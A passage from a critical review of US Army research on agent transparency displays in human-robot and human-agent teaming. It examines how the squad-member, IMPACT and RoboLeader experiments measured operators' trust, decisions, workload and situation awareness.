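The problem from 2015 also affects the projection questions. People were better at saying what would happen to the robot's resources when the screen showed a forecast of those resources, so part of the gain must come from reading the forecast and remembering it during the pause. The gain is still useful, because soldiers could act on a forecast they had merely read. It shows that a good icon can convey a forecast at a glance, but not whether people understood the robot well enough to predict its behaviour unaided.

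However, the display with uncertainty did not significantly beat the smaller displays, although it contained the same forecasts and should have produced the same gain if reading were the whole explanation. The faint blocks may have made the forecasts harder to read. One solid and one faint block mean a low loss that could turn out moderate, which is harder to turn into a single answer than one solid block. But the scores with and without uncertainty did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that uncertainty did harm. It also didn't give participants a decision in which knowing the uncertainty would have helped.

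The 2017 article again reports no difference in workload, and this null result is more informative than the earlier one. Each person rated all the displays, so stable differences between people drop out of the comparison. If ratings were as spread out as in the 2015 experiment and a person's ratings of two displays correlated at 0.5, the 95% interval with 60 people would extend about 4.5 points either side of the difference, compared with 13 points in 2015. The experiment could still have missed a workload increase of a few points, but almost certainly not one of 16 points. Participants also had a second task, so they had less attention to spare.

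Selkowitz and colleagues found greater "cognitive processing" with the higher-level displays, one sign that fuller displays took more effort to use, but the workload ratings stayed the same. People may have thought harder about the robot without finding it tiring, which would be a good outcome. Or the ratings, which participants give from memory, may have been too coarse to show the extra effort.

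Having each participant use all four displays also has a drawback. Someone who starts with Levels 1+2+3 learns the usual reasons for the robot's actions and can use that knowledge later with the Level 1 display. Varying the order spreads this effect across the displays but does not remove it. The effect would tend to shrink the measured differences between displays, so the real gain in awareness may be somewhat larger.

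The researchers' own summaries are more positive than the experiments justify. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that operators' task performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent, both in the squad-member work and in a project with a planning agent. In the squad-member experiments, the improvement was mainly in operators' answers to questions about the robot, and in 2015 their answers did not improve on the questions all groups could answer.

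### Trust, and a robot that makes mistakes

The 2015 results on trust are hard to interpret. On a questionnaire about automated systems in general, trust rose slightly in the zone group (57.2 to 60.7) and fell slightly in the status group (54.6 to 52.7) and the projection group (61.5 to 60.1). These changes differed just significantly across the groups (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly from each other. On a second questionnaire, about the robot itself, the changes in trust did not differ significantly between groups. The zone group's final score was well above the status group's, at 79 against 65 out of 100. But the scores were already 75 and 66 before the experiment began, when the students had seen only a picture of the robot, so the display did not cause most of that gap.

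In the short conference paper *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) concluded that transparency displays are effective for "appropriate trust calibration". To show calibration, an experiment has to compare trust with how often the robot is right, ideally for robots of different quality. This experiment did not vary the robot's reliability.

The experiment with 60 people has the same gap. Trust was highest with Levels 1+2+3, significantly higher than with Level 1 or Levels 1+2, and fell slightly but not significantly when the display added uncertainty. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, describe this levelling off and say that transparency can support proper calibration. The levelling off is compatible with calibration, since people should not trust an agent without limit,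 but it would also appear if people simply liked the clearer screen.

Wright, who led the last of the squad-member experiments, did vary reliability. *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) combined two levels of transparency with two levels of reliability, and each participant experienced all four combinations. Participants looked out for targets while watching a simulated squad and its robot cross a training environment. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), the soldiers always responded correctly to events along the course, but the unreliable robot sometimes misunderstood an event and did the wrong thing.

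Neither transparency nor reliability made a difference to target detection, workload or awareness. A screen that absorbed too much attention should have caused people to miss targets, so the detection result suggests that the more transparent display did not. The awareness result differs from that of the 2017 article, but the two studies made different comparisons. Here, even the less transparent robot showed its actions, the reasons for them and the outcome it expected, and the more transparent one added the underlying logic of its decisions. Wright and colleagues therefore tested whether a deeper explanation helps people who already have a basic one, and found that it did not. A comparison with a status-only display might have given a different result.

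Reliability, however, strongly affected what people thought of the robot. After participants had seen an error, they rated its reliability lower and trusted it less, even when it made no more errors. Their reliability ratings recovered slowly over the following trials, but their confidence in those ratings stayed low until the end. They also found the unreliable robot less likeable, less intelligent and less safe.

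Some of this is reasonable, because an observer's estimate of the robot's reliability should drop after an error and climb back gradually. A robot that has handled 9 of 10 events correctly has a record of 90%, and 20 more correct events raise it to 29 of 30, or 97%. Transparency might speed up this recovery by showing observers which sort of event the robot misreads, so that they can trust it with the rest. The robot's explanation of its logic did not help the squad-member participants in this way. Transparency raised their trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information.

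This may be because the soldiers always did the right thing, so anyone could spot a mistake by seeing the robot act differently from the squad, without consulting its screen. The participants were also observers with no plan to accept or reject, so the experiment could not measure proper use or correct rejection. A display that explains an agent's logic is most likely to be useful when the operator has to judge a proposal before anyone can see how it turns out.

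Lakhmani, who had worked on all of these squad-member experiments, later gave participants a more active part. In *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019), people worked with a simulated robot on a task resembling a cordon-and-search operation, in which troops seal off an area and search it. Some robots only gave information, and others also asked the participant for it, much as the two-way version of the SAT model proposes. People found the robots that asked questions more likeable and intelligent, but missed more targets in a classification task with them. Answering the robot also reduced correct identifications, but only when its display covered its own decisions and not its predictions of the human's decisions.

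## 2015 to 2020: planning agents for several unmanned vehicles

The squad-member participants watched a robot and answered questions about it, but they never had to decide whether to follow its advice. A related project, IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), gave operators that decision. It was funded by the same US Department of Defense initiative, and UxV means an unmanned vehicle of any kind. IMPACT was meant to let one person run a mixed team of vehicles by calling "plays", templates such as a route reconnaissance with a set number of aircraft and ground vehicles. One objective was an agent that could recommend a play, and several of the researchers who developed the SAT model tested how much information such an agent should show.

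### Plan A or Plan B

In the laboratory version, college students played the operator of six vehicles defending a base, with two in the air, two on the ground and two on the water. Before each mission, the student monitored the vehicles' positions and status and received four messages, such as patrol reports, vehicle updates or word from the commander. Only two of the messages mattered for the decision. The student then learned the objective, and the agent proposed Plan A as its recommendation and Plan B as its fallback. The student picked one after considering speed, coverage, the vehicles' capabilities and the messages. Choosing Plan B counted as rejecting the agent's advice.

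Plan A was right in five of every eight missions. In the other three, it was wrong because the agent lacked some information, such as a change in the commander's intent. The agent was simulated, so the experimenters controlled when it was wrong and what it displayed.

This type of error suits a transparency display because the displayed reasons were always accurate, and the operator had to spot what the agent had left out. An agent with a broken sensor or a bad algorithm would display bad reasons, and these experiments don't show whether operators would notice the problem. The results also may not carry over to an agent that is wrong once a week, because an agent that is wrong in 37.5% of missions gives people little chance to become complacent.

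The students could only choose between the two plans. The IMPACT interfaces for trained military personnel also let operators change the agent's constraints and ask for more of its rationale. Operators who can ask for reasons when they need them don't have to read them every time, so a fielded system could require less reading than the laboratory version did.

### Reasons first, then uncertainty

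Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, gave each student 24 missions in three blocks of eight, with a different display in each block:

- Level 1 showed only the plan, for example "A1 sector search on friendly boat".
- Levels 1+2 added the agent's reasons, such as speed, coverage, capabilities and the environment. They appeared in a text box and in a "sprocket", a round chart whose wedges varied in size and colour.
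- Levels 1+2+3 added projection, including uncertainty. A wedge or a vehicle icon could turn transparent, and a line of text might read "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Bhaskara's examples of the third display all concern uncertainty, so a gain from that display may have little to do with forecasts of the outcome.

Suppose the agent recommends a fast boat for a search, and the student has just received a message that the commander now cares more about coverage than speed. With Level 1, the student has to guess why the agent chose that boat. With Levels 1+2, the student can see that the agent chose it for speed, which is no longer the commander's priority. If the message instead reports thick fog, the agent's reasons make the boat look good, and only the line about fog points the student to the weakness in the choice.

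Bhaskara's review gives the rates of proper use and correct rejection for the two fuller displays, along with their gains over the smaller ones. Subtracting the gains gives the Level 1 rates. The last two columns below combine the two rates, weighting proper use by the five right plans in each block and correct rejection by the three wrong ones.

| Display | Proper use | Correct rejection | Good decisions overall | Plan A accepted |
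|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| Levels 1+2 | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Levels 1+2+3 | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

Someone who accepted Plan A every time would have made good decisions 62.5% of the time. Students who saw only the plan did a little better than that, and students with the fullest display did much better. Students accepted Plan A about equally often with all three displays (last column). The extra information therefore helped them tell good plans from bad ones without making them more compliant or more suspicious overall, which is how calibrated trust should appear in behaviour.

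Adding reasons raised proper use by 11 points, and the third display added another 2, which was not significant. Correct rejections rose by 12 points with reasons and by another 14 with the third display. This fits the fog example, since a statement of what the agent doesn't know is most useful when the plan is wrong. It's less clear why showing uncertainty didn't also make students doubt good plans. Perhaps the messages gave them enough information to resolve their doubts.

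Each student saw only three bad plans per display, so a gain of 14 points means that roughly two students in five rejected one more bad plan than before. The group averages can still be reliable, but the data are too sparse to identify which students had calibrated trust.

Mercado and colleagues measured trust with the parts of a questionnaire that cover how a system analyses information and makes decisions, leaving out the parts on gathering information and carrying out decisions. Trust in the agent's analysis did not differ between displays, which they had expected because the supporting information was always accurate. Trust in its decisions was higher with the fullest display than with Level 1, and the middle display did not differ significantly from either.

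The researchers compared trust after the first block, when each student had seen only one display, so this comparison is between different groups of students and is less precise than the comparison of decisions. The agent was right equally often with every display, so a rise in trust does not by itself show better calibration. Students may have rated the agent higher because they were making better decisions with it. The extra trust did not make them accept the agent's plans uncritically, since they also rejected more bad ones.

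The display made no significant difference to NASA-TLX scores, eye-tracking measures of workload or decision time. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which better performance came with more workload and slower responses, as it did for Helldin's fighter pilots, and conclude that transparency brought its benefits "without additional costs". Non-significant differences do not justify that conclusion, particularly for decision time, which did increase with transparency in the next experiment.

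### Separating projection from uncertainty

The third display in the 2016 experiment combined projection with uncertainty, so the experiment could not show which had helped. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two in a follow-up, reported in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. Some of the follow-up's results had appeared in conference papers and reviews from 2016 onwards, so all these publications should count as one experiment.

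Each student used three displays: Levels 1+2, Levels 1+2+3 and Levels 1+2+3+U. The Hawk and Panther plan used earlier to illustrate the transparency levels comes from this experiment. Level 3 included the sentence about arrival times and also showed how well each plan was expected to do on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage.

Students made their best choices with the fullest display, Levels 1+2+3+U. They used good plans and rejected bad ones significantly more often with it than with Levels 1+2. The fullest display adds both projections and uncertainty, so this comparison supports showing the two together but leaves open how much each contributes, as the 2016 experiment had. The follow-up also had no Level 1 display, so it did not retest the benefit of giving reasons, which accounted for most of the rise in proper use in 2016.

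Students' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays. This and the 2016 result suggest that the added information did not make the task feel much harder to students making one decision at a time, though neither result rules out a small increase.

The students made their best choices with the display that showed uncertainty, but they found it the least usable and the one with Levels 1+2+3 the most usable. Their trust in the agent's suggestions was highest without the uncertainty information, while their trust in its analysis was highest with it. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a conference paper on the design of the new interface, reports a similar pattern after flash tests, a focus group and an experiment. Perceived usability seemed to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while performance and reliance on key parts of the interface rose.

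A designer would therefore remove the uncertainty information based on the ratings but keep it based on the decisions. The decisions seem the better guide, because a bad plan for real vehicles does more harm than a slightly annoying display. But the students saw each display only briefly. Operators who dislike a panel may stop reading it after a month, and then it would no longer help their decisions.

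### Why decisions slowed in one experiment only

Students in the follow-up took significantly longer to decide with the fullest display than with Levels 1+2. In the 2016 study, which had almost the same task and agent error rate, the display made no significant difference to decision time.

In 2016, the transparency information was in a text box, in the round chart and in the vehicle icons on the map. For the follow-up, the researchers moved it to a separate area below the map, where text and sliding bars showed most of it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that operators spent the extra time reading and processing the fuller displays.

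That is plausible, but the new layout can't be the whole explanation. All three displays in the follow-up used it, so if it only made people look away from the map, it should have slowed all three. It explains the result only if each added piece of information took longer to absorb in the new layout than in the old one. Text could have that effect, because people have to read a whole sentence about an assumption but can see a wedge turn transparent without reading anything.

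The two experiments also started from different displays. The smallest display in 2016 showed only the plan, so students had to work out for themselves whether it suited the mission. Adding reasons gave them more to read but may have spared them some of this work. The smallest display in the follow-up already included the reasons, so the additions may mostly have given students more to read. The follow-up also gave reasons for both plans, while the reasons Bhaskara describes for the 2016 display concern Plan A. Comparing two sets of reasons, two projections and a list of assumptions takes longer than checking one recommendation.

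The third possibility is that the experiments do not disagree. Decision times vary a lot between people and between missions, so the 2016 experiment may have missed a delay of a few seconds. One significant and one non-significant result do not show that the true delays were different. To show that, someone would have to compare the two delays directly, with their confidence intervals.

Later work gives some support to the explanation based on text. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a study with a similar vehicle task, people made correct decisions faster and reported less workload with high transparency than with medium transparency. The paper attributes this to its icons and graphics, since other studies had mostly used text. But the study compared amounts of information, not formats, so the explanation is still a guess. Of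 the three explanations, extra reading seems the most likely to account for most of the delay, but neither IMPACT experiment held the information constant while changing the format.

In 2016, going from Levels 1+2 to the fullest display raised good decisions from 79.5% to 86%, or about one more good decision in every 15. If this step added 4 seconds per decision, a figure assumed here for illustration, the operator would spend about a minute of extra reading for each bad choice avoided. That would be worthwhile when planning a search around a base, but not when the vehicles had to react to an incoming missile.

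### Better choices without a measure of awareness

None of the IMPACT experiments measured situation awareness, which in the SAT model connects the display to trust and decisions. The researchers varied the display and recorded which plan the students chose, how long they took, how hard they found the work, and how much they trusted and liked the agent. They did not stop the simulation for freeze probes, as researchers did in the later squad-member work, or question the students in real time.

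Still, the students' choices are some evidence of what they knew. To reject a bad Plan A for the right reason, a student had to notice the relevant message, see that it conflicted with the plan, and expect the plan to turn out worse than Plan B. That takes perception, comprehension and projection, though only about one decision. If the more detailed displays had merely made students more suspicious, they would have rejected more good plans as well, but in the 2016 figures they rejected fewer. So it's reasonable to infer that more students understood what was wrong with the bad plans when the display gave them more information.

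It is harder to say how deep that understanding went. If the screen lists fog as an unknown and a message also mentions fog, a student can match the two words and pick Plan B without working out how fog affects a boat. The decision would still be good and the display useful, but the student might not cope if the fog lifted halfway through the mission, which the experiments did not test.

A student's choice of plan for one mission also does not show whether the student knew where the rest of the six vehicles under their control were or what was approaching the base. An operator who spends a few more seconds on a panel below the map may know more about the agent's plan and less about everything else. Neither plan choices nor a workload questionnaire would reveal that loss.

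Unchanged choices are also weak evidence that awareness stayed the same. A student can understand both plans perfectly and still misjudge which one the commander would prefer, so a display may improve awareness without changing choices. This could matter for proper use in 2016, which was already at 87% with reasons and had little room to rise.

In a more recent paper, *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the extra information in a vehicle-management display with and without a recommendation. They expected the information to help more when there was no recommendation. People did seem to examine it more closely in that case, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The IMPACT experiments always paired the information with a recommendation, so part of the improvement in those experiments may depend on having a specific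 plan to check.

Later studies of the same kind of task have still rarely measured situation awareness. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, higher transparency improved every outcome measured, including accuracy, decision time and workload, but situation awareness was not among them. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found six experiments in which people responded to an agent's proposals. Only one measured awareness, and in it transparency improved scores on SAGAT freeze probes but not on the SART self-rating.

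In 2017, Bhaskara called for researchers to measure operators' awareness and mental models (their understanding of how the agent works) directly. This would be fairly easy in the IMPACT task. The experimenter could stop some missions just before the student chooses a plan and ask which message concerns Plan A, where the second aircraft is, and which plan would finish first if the fog stayed. If the students who chose well also scored well on the questions about the plan, understanding would be a likely cause of their good choices. If they scored worse than before on the questions about the aircraft, the display would have reduced their awareness of the wider situation.

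## 2015 to 2018: a convoy adviser that explains its reasons

The IMPACT students chose better plans when the agent gave its reasons, but nobody asked them what they knew about the situation. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments, each with 60 participants, that recorded operators' decisions about an agent's advice and tested their situation awareness while they worked.

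RoboLeader is a software agent that links one human supervisor with several robots. It collects information from the robots, plans their routes and passes on commands. Earlier studies had found that it reduced operators' perceived workload, but according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, operators became complacent when it had a high level of autonomy. Wright and colleagues wanted to know whether operators would check its advice more carefully if it gave reasons.

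Wright first presented this work in a doctoral dissertation, *Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming and Its Effect on Complacent Behavior* (2016). Several conference papers and reviews repeat parts of it, and all of these describe the same 120 people.

### The convoy task

Each participant supervised a convoy of three simulated vehicles on a planned route through a city: their own manned vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. Six times in each half-hour mission, a map icon warned of a possible hazard ahead, such as dense fog or a sniper, and RoboLeader recommended a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. Over three missions, RoboLeader made 18 recommendations, of which 12 were right and 6 were wrong.

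Participants could spot wrong recommendations by reading the commander's messages, which appeared in a separate window and sometimes reported that a hazard had cleared. They therefore had enough information to decide correctly without RoboLeader, but the messages were hard to keep track of because a new one arrived about every 30 seconds and some were meant for other units. Participants also had to click on hostile people in the camera feeds and answer the commander's requests for information, which served as real-time awareness queries.

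Each participant saw only one type of message from RoboLeader:

- The notice said that a change of route was recommended.
- The reason message added the cause, for example "Activity in area: Dense Fog".
- The time-stamped message gave the cause and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information.

The adviser's reason corresponds to Level 2 transparency in the SAT model. The time stamp doesn't clearly fit any level. Wright and colleagues included it to make operators think about the quality of the information. They told operators what the time stamp meant but not how to use it.

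Suppose the commander has written that the fog has lifted, and RoboLeader then recommends a detour. An operator who sees only the recommendation has to work out which hazard prompted it. If the recommendation includes the word "fog", the operator can easily connect it to the commander's message. If it also shows that the fog report is four hours old, the operator may decide that the fog has had time to clear, or may wonder whether RoboLeader has information the commander doesn't.

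Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, and the simulation then paused until they made their choice. This pause makes the decision times less informative, because thinking for longer hardly interfered with participants' other tasks, whereas it would in a moving convoy.

### Experiment 1: the reason helped and the time stamp undid much of the gain

In the first experiment, participants knew about hazards only on the planned route. The researchers told them that the detour was at least as safe. Each group had 20 people. Participants were 21 years old on average and had about 90 minutes of training.

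On average, participants who saw the notice accepted 3.25 of the 6 wrong recommendations, those who saw the reason accepted 1.14, and those who saw the time-stamped message accepted 2.65. The table converts these figures to rates. Its d′ column is a rough estimate, calculated from the group averages, of how well each group told right advice from wrong. It is zero if people accept both equally often, and it rises as the gap between the two acceptance rates grows.

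| Message | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All advice accepted | d′ | Correct decisions (of 18) | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 93% | 46% | 80% | 1.4 | 14.10 | 7.6 s |
| Reason | 91% | 81% | 67% | 2.2 | 15.70 | 7.5 s |
| Reason and time stamp | 94% | 56% | 77% | 1.7 | 14.70 | 8.1 s |

Showing the reason reduced wrong acceptances by about two out of a possible six (95% interval 0.9 to 3.3, p = 0.001) without making people noticeably more suspicious of good advice. People in this group accepted 67% of all recommendations, which is how often RoboLeader was right, and took no longer to decide. Adding the time stamp increased wrong acceptances by about 1.5 (interval 0.3 to 2.7, p = 0.016).

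These are the firmest results in the report. The overall gain in correct decisions is less certain (p = 0.053), and a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 12. Wright and colleagues tested many measures and treated several results with p-values just above 0.05 as effects, so the weaker findings deserve some scepticism.

The reason group made the best decisions but trusted RoboLeader least. Its trust score averaged 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 58.6 for the notice group and 61.6 for the time-stamp group. Only the difference between the reason and time-stamp groups was significant. The reason group also found RoboLeader less usable than the other two groups did. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that transparency need not raise trust. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and the people who noticed its errors most often gave it lower ratings. As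 in the IMPACT follow-up, a designer who relied on ratings alone would have chosen a worse display.

### Experiment 2: hazards on both roads

For the second experiment, Wright and colleagues recruited 60 new people and showed them hazards on the detour as well as on the planned route. The reason message was much longer, listing each hazard and how heavily RoboLeader had weighed it, for example a potential bomb (high), a potential sniper (medium) and dense fog (low). The time-stamped message also gave the age of each item.

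| Message | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All advice accepted | d′ | Correct decisions (of 18) | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 69% | 83% | 51% | 1.5 | 13.20 | 10.9 s |
| Reason | 68% | 85% | 51% | 1.5 | 13.30 | 12.5 s |
| Reason and time stamp | 74% | 75% | 58% | 1.3 | 13.40 | 12.5 s |

Giving a reason made almost no difference this time. Participants given only a notice rejected 83% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in Experiment 1, which Wright and colleagues take as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency. But they also rejected nearly a third of the good advice, and their d′ was about the same as in the first experiment, so they seem to have become more willing to reject advice but not much better at telling good advice from bad.

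Wright and colleagues suggest a likely cause: the map showed one piece of information about the planned road and two about the detour, which gave people more grounds for refusing the detour. They cite a 1993 paper by Shafir on how people choose and reject options, and warn that the comparison between the two experiments is not fair.

The longer messages probably took longer to deal with. Participants given reasons decided about 1.7 seconds more slowly than those with the notice. The difference was not significant overall (p = 0.083) but was significant for correct acceptances (p = 0.018). In Experiment 1, where the reason was only a few words, there was no sign of a delay.

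### What operators knew

The awareness queries appeared as requests from the commander, and participants picked an answer in the message window while the mission continued. Each mission had six queries for each awareness level:

- Level 1 queries were about the street, such as how many dump trucks the convoy had passed or who was standing behind a wall.
- Level 2 queries asked why the convoy was on its current route. Participants ticked all the hazards that applied, or "Route Clear".
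- Level 3 queries asked how safe the current route would be, from completely safe to completely unsafe.

These are better tests than the squad-member question about why the robot's resources had fallen. RoboLeader's messages contained nothing about dump trucks, so a fuller message could not reveal the Level 1 answers. The reason message named a hazard that could be a Level 2 answer, but so did the map icon that everyone saw. The table shows average scores, but some individual scores were below zero, so the scoring must have deducted points for wrong answers.

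| Experiment and awareness level | Notice | Reason | Reason and time stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| 1, comprehension | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
| 1, projection | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |
| 2, perception | 1.60 | 2.25 | 1.55 |
| 2, comprehension | 14.80 | 13.20 | 15.20 |
| 2, projection | 2.90 | 0.45 | 2.00 |

Giving a reason did not significantly raise awareness at any level in either experiment, including comprehension, where the SAT model predicts a gain. The comprehension score rose by 1.75 points in Experiment 1 and fell in Experiment 2. The rise could easily be chance, because individual scores in those groups had standard deviations of nearly 4 points.

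In Experiment 1, people who saw the time stamp scored higher on perception than those who saw only the reason (p = 0.019), and projection scores tended to rise from the notice group to the reason group to the time-stamp group (p = 0.041 for the trend). The time-stamp group had the best awareness scores but made worse decisions than the reason group, which had the lowest perception score.

Wright and colleagues suspect that the time-stamp group put less effort into route decisions and so had more attention left for the street. This is possible, but the three groups found almost the same number of hostile people (44.5, 45.1 and 44.8), and a group watching the street more closely should have found more. The higher scores may be chance, since Experiment 2 did not reproduce them. The rise in projection makes some sense, because the age of a report helps show whether a hazard is still there, but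 it did not recur either.

Wright and colleagues also compared awareness between the experiments and found better comprehension in Experiment 2 for the notice and time-stamp groups. They attribute this to the extra information on the map. But the top comprehension score was 18 in Experiment 1 and 25 in Experiment 2. Participants could probably earn more points with more hazards to tick, so at least part of the gain may come from the scoring.

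Giving a reason can therefore improve decisions without measurably raising awareness. Perhaps people in the reason group knew no more about the city than the others but could more easily tell which of the facts they knew mattered for the decision. The queries would not have detected this, because none covered what RoboLeader had overlooked.

### What it cost them

Average workload scores on the weighted NASA-TLX were similar in all the groups:

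| Experiment | Notice | Reason | Reason and time stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |

Wright and colleagues had predicted that workload would rise with each addition, but none of the differences was significant. The 95% interval for workload with the reason, compared with the notice, runs from about 8 points lower to 9 points higher in Experiment 1, and from 12 lower to 4 higher in Experiment 2. The second interval makes an increase of more than about 4 points unlikely, even with the longer messages. The pause at each decision may have helped by letting participants read without falling behind.

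On the separate scales in Experiment 1, the time-stamp group reported less frustration than the reason group (34 against 48.5) and less time pressure (46 against 62), but neither difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing six scales. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) link greater effort to more complacent behaviour in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*. In the 2017 report, however, the time stamp hardly changed the effort ratings, which were 76 for the notice, 71 for the reason and 72 for the time stamp.

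The eye-tracking data add little. In Experiment 1, only 12 people per group had complete data, and the groups did not differ in pupil size or in the number or length of their fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point). In Experiment 2, pupils were larger (p = 0.045) with the notice (3.77 mm) than with the reason (3.43 mm) or the time stamp (3.48 mm). This could mean that having no reasons was harder, but each group contained different people, and pupil size varies from person to person, so the difference may not come from the displays.

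Secondary-task performance suffered only in Experiment 2, where the time-stamp group found 40.3 targets and the reason group 47.7 (p = 0.052). In Experiment 1, participants made fewer false alarms with the reason than with the notice (16.4 against 20.8).

### Were the operators complacent?

Wright and colleagues count every wrong acceptance as complacent behaviour, but an operator can check carefully and still make a mistake. They use decision time to distinguish complacency from honest error, assuming that a complacent operator answers quickly.

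The response times in Experiment 1 don't show that the notice group accepted recommendations without checking them. People in that group took 8.0 seconds on average when they wrongly accepted advice and 7.5 seconds when they rightly rejected it, but unchecked acceptances should have been faster. In the reason group, wrong acceptances were quicker (6.1 seconds), which the researchers call a possible sign of complacency, although this group made the fewest of them. Elsewhere they interpret the same group's slightly shorter overall time as a sign of better performance. Response time is a weak test if a faster response can count as either complacency or better performance.

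The distribution of errors is more informative. Eight people in Experiment 1 accepted all six wrong recommendations. Six of the eight had only the notice, and their acceptance looks like blanket deference. The eye-tracking data could have settled the question by showing whether they looked at the commander's messages before accepting each detour, but the 2017 report gives only averages over whole missions.

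### Who benefits from reasons

The researchers also measured spatial ability, working memory, attentional control and "complacency potential", which they assessed with a questionnaire on attitudes to automation. Complacency potential made no difference in Experiment 1. In Experiment 2, people with low complacency potential rejected more wrong advice (p = 0.008). This gap was large in the reason and time-stamp groups and absent in the notice group. The 2018 paper therefore suggests that reasons may harm people prone to complacency and that displays should adapt to the individual.

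That conclusion is premature because the gap did not vary significantly with the message, and the reason group contained only five low scorers. High scorers also rejected more good advice and trusted RoboLeader less, whereas complacent people should do the opposite. The questionnaire may have identified people who were worse at the task in general.

The uneven split, a result of chance in assigning people to groups, may also have hidden a benefit of giving reasons in Experiment 2. Fifteen of the 20 people in the reason group scored high on complacency potential, compared with 8 in the notice group. Across the whole experiment, each extra point on the questionnaire went with 0.276 fewer correct decisions. The reason group averaged about 4 points more than the notice group, so it would be expected to make about 1.1 fewer correct decisions even if both groups had seen the same messages. Reasons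 may therefore have helped nearly as much as in Experiment 1. This estimate is crude because it assumes that the questionnaire score mattered equally in every group.

Spatial and memory skills mattered too. In Experiment 1, people who were good at mentally rotating objects gained more from the reason than others. In Experiment 2, people with a good sense of direction had much higher comprehension scores when they received reasons, and those with more working memory scored higher throughout. Wright and colleagues ran dozens of these comparisons, and the traits that mattered changed from one experiment to the next, so no single result is reliable. It is still plausible that a long message helps operators who can combine it with the map and burdens those who can't.

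### Ambiguity or amount?

Wright and colleagues conclude that the time stamp did harm because it was ambiguous, so operators did not know how to interpret it and deferred to RoboLeader. Elsewhere in the report, they say instead that the extra information overwhelmed or overworked people. Designers should shorten the message if the amount of information is to blame, but if the problem is ambiguity, they should explain the time stamp or replace it with something clearer.

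Three results from the experiments favour ambiguity:

- The time stamp added only a few words. The reason message in Experiment 2 was far longer than the time-stamped message in Experiment 1, yet its readers rejected 85% of wrong advice. The comparison is imperfect because the map in Experiment 2 encouraged rejection.
- Overloaded people should report a higher workload, and the time-stamp groups had the lowest average workload in both experiments.
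- The time stamp did not affect everyone alike. Of the 12 people in Experiment 1 who got all 18 decisions right, 6 were in the time-stamp group. An overload would probably have pulled most people down a little. A number that each person has to interpret for themselves could produce a few excellent scores alongside some very poor ones.

But the researchers did not measure ambiguity. They did not ask participants what they thought the time stamp meant, and they do not say whether older reports were more often wrong. If age had nothing to do with accuracy, the time stamp was a distraction, and explaining it would not have made it useful. It may also have made the advice look better founded than it was, which would fit the high trust ratings.

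The amount of information may have mattered in Experiment 2, where the time-stamped message gave an age for every hazard and participants who read it found fewer targets. Wrong acceptances rose from 0.90 to 1.50 in that experiment, but the rise was not significant (interval −0.3 to 1.5), so it neither confirms nor rules out the harm found earlier.

A direct test would be simple and need three groups. One would see the time stamp as before, another would see it with a rule such as "treat fog reports older than three hours as expired", and a third would see an equally long addition with an obvious meaning. If only the unexplained time stamp did harm, ambiguity would be the cause. The 2018 paper acknowledges that the results might change with less ambiguous information.

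The best evidence that showing more information can do harm comes from an earlier study of route planning. *The Effects of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments in which a remote supervisor guided a squad of soldiers on foot through a city. The Army report of the same year, *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, has the same four authors and almost the same title, so the two should count as one study.

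In the task Bhaskara describes, participants chose between three routes at each checkpoint, aiming to reach the destination using as few resources as possible. The simplest display coloured stretches of each route red, yellow or green according to the time or energy they would take. A fuller display added text boxes and a bar graph with the reasoning. The fullest added another bar graph showing how each choice would affect resource use over the whole mission.

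More information made the choices worse, but did not seem to affect workload or response time. This is odd, because the last graph showed exactly what participants were trying to minimise, and its meaning was much clearer than a report's age. Participants also chose between routes instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation, so complacency is a less likely explanation here than for RoboLeader. Perhaps people who had both colours and graphs gave too much weight to the colours, or tried to use everything and lost track of the total.

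Bhaskara's review concludes from five studies that too much transparency can reduce performance. The supporting evidence comes from this study and the first RoboLeader experiment, both led by Wright, while the IMPACT results suggest the opposite.

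## 2017 to 2023: what the reviews and meta-analyses concluded

By 2017 the Army experiments had produced conflicting results. In IMPACT, students chose better plans with each addition to the display, while in RoboLeader, supervisors made worse decisions once the display added a time stamp to the reason it gave. Reviewers looked for an overall pattern, first by comparing the experiments and later by averaging their results. The reviews covered between 5 and 81 studies, and their conclusions ranged from a large benefit to no demonstrable benefit.

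### Five studies from one programme

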